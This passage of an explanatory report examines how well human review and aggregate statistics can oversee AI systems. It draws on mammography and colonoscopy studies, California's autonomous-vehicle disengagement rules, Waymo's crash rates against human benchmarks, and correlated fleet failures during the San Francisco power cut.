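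When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. If the people's errors were independent of the AI's, and people changed their answers only when the AI disagreed, they chose the right answer in about 60% of disagreements. They needed to do so in 69% to match the AI. In a bird-identification task where the AI was also right 73% of the time, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, although they did not test this.

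Most of those systems predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for newer experiments with generative systems and extract the results from 420 papers. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some extraction errors may remain.

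These averages do not show that review must fail. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. A typical participant completed 30 cases in one session without finding out when the AI had been wrong. When participants received both AI explanations and feedback on outcomes, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30, though the margin of error includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

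Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this too is only a correlation. The usual arrangement, in which a person reconsiders the AI's complete answer, is probably a poor use of someone who is less accurate than the AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest medical evidence comes from a trial that divided the work between radiologists and AI. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

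Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to examine the images before displaying the program's marks on suspicious areas. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

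The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Outcome | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
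|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is an 18% increase, so the new procedure passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, which matches the counts (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

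Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed by then without AI support. Finding them sooner may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

MASAI's results support a workflow that includes radiologists, but they don't show how the program would perform alone. The program gave 7.2% of examinations the highest score, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. A clinic that recalled everyone with a high score would have a very different false-alarm rate. Jessie Gommers, the first author of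 the final report, said in the ASCO Post article *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every examination.

Before AI is used without human assistance, it needs to be tested that way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such a test for diabetic eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, a program working without a specialist had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

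### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Reviewers can correct a system only if they notice its errors, and seeing its answer can make those errors harder to notice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

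An AI that fails to flag a problem can also mislead reviewers. In one study, ten British breast-screening readers examined cancers that the AI had missed. They detected a median of 71% when reading alone and 39% when reading with the AI. Training may not be enough to prevent AI errors from misleading people. Physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong advice, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

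These experiments contained far more AI errors than usually occur in clinics, so they exaggerate the overall harm from over-reliance. In the opening example, a reviewer who accepts every answer is right 95% of the time, five percentage points more than when working alone. But the review then wastes the reviewer's time and gives no protection if the system gets worse.

People can also rely on a system too little. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

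Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills that reviewers need. A 2025 study, which Sánchez also discusses, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

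The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so a change in the patients or in working conditions could also explain the drop. The study also does not show whether the effect lasts. Even if the whole drop was a loss of skill, AI could still be worth using. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Assuming the smaller gain, and a six-point loss whenever the software is off, average detection improves if doctors have AI for more than about 40% of examinations. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different hospitals.

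The loss would matter more for review. If the reviewer in the opening example fell from 90% to 84% accuracy, the system would be right in 78% of their disagreements instead of 68%, and the reviewer would find it harder to add anything. Lange hopes that reviewers who keep weighing their own reasons will keep their skills. But everyone in the Polish study still made the final decision, so keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough to preserve skills.

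### What can't be seen one case at a time

Some faults appear only across many cases, so even a highly skilled reviewer is unlikely to notice them. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to calculate either figure.

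Finding such faults requires oversight of the whole system, which needs different information from the review of individual decisions. Suppose the system in the opening example drifts from 95% to 90% accuracy. Its disagreements with a reviewer who is 90% accurate rise from 14% to 18% of cases. A reviewer who sees 100 cases would expect 18 disagreements instead of 14, but chance alone often moves the count by that much. For someone who collects 10,000 cases, the expected count rises from 1,400 to 1,800, far more than chance would explain.

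This check works even if the reviewer is wrong in most disagreements, but only if reviewers record their answers before seeing the system's. If they copy the system, the disagreement rate stays near zero however inaccurate the system becomes. A rise in disagreements could mean that either the system or the reviewers have got worse, and telling which requires confirmed diagnoses. The hip-fracture audit also relied on these to find the drop in sensitivity at a new hospital. Sánchez proposes monitoring both disagreement rates and doctors' unassisted skill, but notes that no one has yet shown that this makes patients safer.

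A system can predict accurately but be predicting the wrong thing. Comparing its predictions with outcomes won't reveal this, so someone has to ask whether the objective is right. Sánchez describes a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs well, but hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, ranking patients by illness instead raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

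An insurer would need another kind of check to catch deliberate attacks, because a few altered scans from one clinic would hardly change the overall disagreement rate. It would need to compare clinics or hire people to try to fool its program. These people don't have to be more accurate than the system on ordinary cases. Amateurs, for example, can see the danger to KataGo's ring of stones, although KataGo would beat them in any normal game.

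## What do disengagement reports and crash records show about driverless cars?

The safety driver in a test car reviews the system's driving and can overrule it at any moment. But a driver who takes the wheel never finds out what the car would have done, whereas a hospital eventually gets a confirmed diagnosis. Crash records avoid this problem because they count what happened, but collecting enough crashes for a useful comparison takes millions of miles, and collecting enough fatal crashes takes far more.

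### What did California count?

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement occurred when a car's automated mode was deactivated because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. In a car without a driver, it occurred when the mode had to be deactivated for the safety of the occupants or the public. Every company with a permit to test automated cars on California's roads had to report its disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year.

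The last reports covered December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than 9 million test miles in that period, and the Assembly's paper adds that 4.192 million of them were driverless. Companies did not have to report on simulations, private roads or driving in other states, or to report disengagements in services running under a deployment permit, which is the permit for regular commercial operation. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to September 2025. The reports left out whatever miles it drove under its deployment permit, although that was the service most passengers were using.

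The DMV also warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. A simple model shows why. Suppose a car meets h hard situations per mile, and its safety driver takes over in a share t of them. Then

miles per disengagement = 1 / (h × t).

If a company tests on quiet streets with one hard situation per 1,000 miles, and its drivers take over in a quarter of such situations, it will report 4,000 miles per disengagement. If a second company runs identical software downtown, where there are ten hard situations per 1,000 miles, and tells its drivers to take over in three-quarters of them, it will report 133 miles. The first company would look 30 times better because of its route and its instructions to drivers. Miles per disengagement doesn't measure what matters most for safety, which is the share of hard situations in which the car would have crashed. A company could also improve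 its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

The reports were more useful as a list of situations in which a system needed help. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, says that about 95% of disengagements and accidents happen in situations that are routine for people. If he is right, these records, like the hip-fracture audit, point to mistakes that a person would seldom make.

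In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to falsely indicate that the car's estimated position was wrong. The automated system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A count of disengagements would include this as just one event, but its description identified a fault that the company could correct and showed that switching off can itself be dangerous.

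### What replaced the reports?

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. They replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures.

| Measure | What companies report | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Malfunctions that stop the system driving reliably, including those where a test driver took over | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisations | Stops in a traffic lane that end only when a person drives or retrieves the car | Testing and deployment |
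| Hard braking | Slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
| Miles driven | Total distance | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The same details that federal regulators require | Testing and deployment |

A test driver's precautionary takeover no longer counts unless something has malfunctioned. The braking measure depends much less on judgement because the car's instruments can record it. However, a company that tests in heavy traffic will still report more braking. Police can also now issue notices for traffic violations, and companies must pass these notices on to the DMV.

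The immobilisation reports cover stops that crash statistics miss, such as when Waymo cars stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether others from the same fleet stopped at the same time.

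### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, whether in testing or in service. Waymo publishes crash rates based on its own reports and mileage. According to its 24 September release (Waymo, 2026), its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle was also 82% lower, and the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. Waymo's previous update, in June, gave reductions of 82%, 82% and 94%, so the reductions held steady as the service grew.

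The serious-injury figure rests on only about three crashes, judging by the published numbers, while the benchmark predicts about 58. Because chance can shift such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. But Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and leaves a case out of the category if it can't obtain the report in time.

The benchmark starts with police records from the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles in crashes on ordinary streets and divide by the miles that people drove there. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They then adjust for location, because crash rates are higher in dense districts and robotaxis spend much of their time there. If r(a) is the human crash rate in area a, and w(a) is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, the adjusted benchmark is

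B = the sum of w(a) × r(a) over all areas.

If a service drove half its miles in a district with 6 crashes per million miles and half in one with 2, its benchmark would be 4 crashes per million miles, even if most people in the city drove in the district with the lower crash rate.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers raise the injury benchmark. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably slightly understates Waymo's reductions in those crashes.

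The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate also counts vehicles, since the company includes every crash that one of its cars is in. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

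Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93. But it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, which is only 48% fewer than predicted and about half of its total. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of 78 crashes it examined, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026.

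The driverless car may still have done something wrong in these crashes. In 2023 NHTSA investigated Cruise, a rival company, after its cars braked hard inappropriately, causing other drivers to run into them. Cruise corrected its software. This is one reason to collect braking reports and to include every crash in the comparison, regardless of who was at fault.

### What did the insurance institute find?

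The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those that were not on a public road, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

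Many of these incidents were trivial by human standards, because companies then had to report any physical contact. So the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a driver.

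| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| IIHS, 50 million miles | Any police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
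| IIHS, 50 million miles | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The 68% figure is lower than the 82% mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. When the institute looked at injuries alone, it found an 81% reduction. The two injury reductions are almost the same even though the underlying rates are very different. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes and adds unreported crashes to the human figures, while the institute leaves out incidents that people wouldn't normally report and doesn't adjust the human figures. Waymo's comparison therefore has rates about two and a half times as high as the institute's for both its cars and human drivers, so the ratio between the two hardly changes.

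Comparing human crash rates city by city gives a better test of Waymo's benchmark. In Phoenix, the institute found 1.33 injury crashes per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes raises that to 1.96, close to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The same calculation gives 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's 2.49, but 1.87 in San Francisco, far below Waymo's 6.71.

Much of that gap probably reflects geography. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but it strongly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that the overall benchmark predicts. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco figure of 6.71 with the institute's 1.87 would lower Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. This probably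 understates the reduction, since dense city streets are more dangerous, but even then Waymo's cars would be much safer than the benchmark.

The institute's analysis is independent, but the mileage figures and crash descriptions come from Waymo, and two of the researchers had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Their classification also matched other evidence fairly well, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the incidents the researchers judged reportable and 16% of the rest.

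### Objections to the comparison

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from driving with no one on board. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Of the 33 crashes with occupied cars, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of the 31 with empty cars. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. The rate would then be 0.58 per million miles, still roughly 60% below the human rate. Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

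Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has argued that Waymo's safety claims mean little without information about how much its remote staff help the cars. Waymo replies that these staff advise the cars in unusual situations, and that an outside auditor found the arrangement in line with good practice. The crash rate is still a correct measure of the cars and remote staff together, but a city that relies on it is also relying on the staffing, and nobody outside the company knows how many cars each person supports. The record would be weaker evidence if each person had to support many more cars.

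Liu complained that comparing Waymo's cars with all human driving is unfair because they had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving out freeways solves only part of this problem. In the institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for the difference. They couldn't adjust for time of day either. This may make human drivers look better in the comparison, because crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

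Other critics cite citywide totals, which are a poor test of Waymo. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths rose from 26 to 27. In 2024, Waymo's cars drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove about 10.5 billion miles on ordinary roads in the wider urban area. Waymo's share was higher within the city itself and has grown since, but small changes in how everyone else drives could easily hide its effect.

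The totals would matter more if robotaxis led to more driving. For this reason, Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to judge safety by deaths per person rather than per mile. At the rates Waymo reports, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But someone who switches from a train to a robotaxi replaces no human driving, so that trip adds risk even if the car is much safer than a human driver.

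In December, Northeastern Global News (2025) quoted an academic who thought Waymo's statistics showed its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, but that calling them safer was a leap. Liu told Zipper around the same time that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since answered part of that complaint. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that on a limited scale these cars are safer than human drivers. The evidence now supports him for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates.

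### Safer than which drivers?

Both analyses compare the cars with the average human driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that this measures the cars against how people actually drive, not how well they could. The average is the right reference for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful friend needs a comparison with drivers like that friend.

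No one has published a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers that would allow this comparison. Police may record that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but these tests measure responses to particular situations rather than crashes per mile.

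The published rates at least show how good a careful driver would have to be. Attentive drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo's figure, and a rate for all police-reportable crashes 68% below the average to match the institute's. These are demanding standards, because even a perfectly attentive driver can't prevent every collision that someone else causes, but we can't rule out that the best drivers meet them.

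Drivers of newer cars offer a partial comparison. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, led a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Drivers of these newer cars had about a fifth fewer such claims than drivers in general, which reduced Waymo's lead only slightly.

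### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of p per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of fatal crashes per mile is below about 3/n after n miles without one. Zipper puts the US average at about one death per 80 million miles, so a company would need 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars did better.

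Even a car whose true rate was half the average would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing the 240 million miles without a fatal crash. If a car were only 20% safer than average, it would take more than 4 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the improvement. In a 2016 study that Zipper quotes, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Koopman more recently estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion.

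The rule of three no longer applies to Waymo, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. After k of them, the upper bound becomes m/n, where m solves

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05.

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show fewer than one per 80 million | Miles needed to show fewer than one per 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 240 million | 136 million |
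| 1 | 4.7 / n | 380 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 504 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 620 million | 352 million |

Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, and says that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In one, according to Boing Boing (2025), an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled.

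Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the fleet's 127 million miles by two deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the US average of one per 80 million. The difference is very weak evidence that the fleet is less safe than average, because a fleet that exactly matched the US average would have two or more deaths over that distance almost half the time.

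The comparison also mixes units, because the US figure counts deaths while Waymo's counts fatal crashes involving its cars. When a two-car crash kills one person, the US figure rises by one, but both drivers have been in a fatal crash. The US average also includes freeways. In the institute's data, which are a closer match, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, or one per 45 million miles. By that standard, Waymo's two in 127 million miles is better than average rather than worse, though the difference could still be chance.

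In June 2026 the Assembly's paper still said that automated-vehicle companies had reported two deaths in total to NHTSA since 2021. If Waymo's count remained at two through the end of that month, its rate was one fatal crash per 136 million miles. The upper bound on that rate was one per 43 million, slightly too high to rule out the human rate of one per 45 million. Average human drivers covering the same distance would have about six fatal crashes on average, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo therefore came close to the usual standard of proof against this human rate, but was far from it against a rate of one death per 80 million miles.

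In August, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). If that was the company's third fatal crash, it would now need about 352 million miles to meet the same standard. Leaving the crash out because another driver caused it would be a mistake, unless the benchmark also excluded every human driver who was blameless in a fatal crash.

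A low death rate is a plausible inference from the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which include fatal ones, but it assumes that a serious crash with a robotaxi is no more likely to kill someone than a serious crash between human drivers. Liu suspects that serious robotaxi crashes might be deadlier, because passengers in hired cars often don't wear seat belts. At least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos in the institute's study. If Waymo counted both fatal crashes among its three serious ones, as its definition requires, then two-thirds were fatal, compared with roughly a tenth for human drivers. Three crashes are far too few to show whether the assumption holds.

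Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it does not report them separately. It also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but a set of human crashes can't include those that only a robotaxi would cause.

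### New software and new cities

All of these calculations treat the miles as if one unchanging driver had covered them, but Waymo updates its software often, and the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo cars were recalled in December 2025 after driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have been responsible.

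Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that it tests every version before release. If the count restarted with each version, the time needed to collect enough miles would depend on the type of crash. Understanding AI estimated that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months it examined, or about 3 million a week. At Waymo's usual rate, that means about two injury crashes a week, while a fleet that matched the human benchmark would have about eleven. An update that made the cars as dangerous as the average driver would show up in the crash counts within a week or two. But showing that a new version causes fewer deaths than the average driver would take a year and a half at that pace, even if it had no fatal crashes, and Waymo would have replaced the software long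 before then.

Pooled mileage can also hide a bad update. If one version drove 5 million miles at the human benchmark rate before Waymo fixed it, it would cause about 15 extra injury crashes but raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.73. A regulator who watched only the overall rate would probably miss the problem. It makes more sense to use the pooled record as evidence that Waymo generally produces safe versions, and to check each new version for common types of crash as soon as it is on the road.

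Crash rates are also uncertain when Waymo has driven few miles in a new city. By the end of 2024, it had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin, with two police-reportable crashes, and Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate 3% above the human one. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and was reporting 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. Over the first 555,000 miles, neither two crashes nor zero would have been a good basis for deciding whether to allow Waymo in Austin.

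Some conditions are almost entirely missing from the record. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so even many more miles in Phoenix would not show how the cars would handle a Minneapolis winter.

The record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Waymo's rivals don't publish comparable mileage, so the institute could count 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but couldn't calculate their crash rate. Its researchers want every company to report its miles by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. They also doubt that reading crash descriptions one by one will remain practical as fleets grow. California's new rules require mileage from every company with a permit, which should make it possible to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors there.

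## Can a lower average failure rate come with larger disasters?

A crash rate gives the average number of crashes per mile, but not how many happen together. This hardly matters with human drivers, because one person's mistake seldom causes many others. Vehicles that run the same software can share a fault, and many may then fail at once. Averages can also mislead when rare cases do extreme harm, or when an adversary chooses when the system fails.

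### A thousand people or one system

If a service employs 1,000 people who each fail independently on 1% of days, an average of ten fail each day, with a standard deviation of about 3. A day with 30 or more failures would come about once in 13,000 years.

One automated system now replaces them all. It fails on 0.1% of days, but when it does, it fails in all 1,000 places. The average drops from ten failures a day to one. A typical 1,000 days has 999 days with no failures and one day with 1,000.

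Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Let a failure on an ordinary day do 1 unit of harm, and let each failure do m units when all 1,000 happen together. The average daily harm is then

10 for the people and 0.001 × 1,000 × m = m for the system.

The system is better if m is below 10. If the failures are letters posted a day late, m is probably close to 1, and the system is clearly better. If they are ambulances that don't arrive, m could be far above 10, because there are no other ambulances to send.

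| Harm from n failures in one day | Average daily harm, people | Average daily harm, system |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 1 |
| n^1.5 | 33 | 32 |
| n² | 110 | 1,000 |
| n, plus 20,000 if n exceeds 100 | 10 | 21 |

Assuming that people fail independently is generous, because they can all catch the same flu or learn from the same bad manual. If the correlation between any two people's failures were only 0.01, the standard deviation of daily failures would rise from about 3 to 10. Even then, a day with 1,000 failures would be practically impossible.

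The system's record would probably also make it look safer than it is. It has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without failing, and the 1,000 places would then have 365,000 days of flawless work between them. Applying the rule of three to that total would put the daily failure rate below about one in 120,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000. The rule assumes independent trials, and 1,000 copies that share every fault provide only one independent trial a day.

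Backups have the same problem, since a second copy with the same blind spots misses whatever the first one missed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

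On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

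The county transportation authority, SFCTA, said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says that Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city. The larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes it as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each.

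People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

The harm can grow faster than the number of requests because unanswered requests pile up. If remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and 500 arrive each hour, most cars get an answer quickly. If 1,200 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, so a car that asks after two hours has 1,200 requests ahead of it and waits two hours. According to commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order.

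The power cut also made each stall more dangerous, because the cars stopped just when the city most needed clear roads. Measuring the harm of stalls on ordinary days would not have revealed this added danger.

Waymo suspended the service that evening and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional outages to help the cars cross dark intersections more decisively. Other kinds of disruption could still strand them. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor afterwards wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough."

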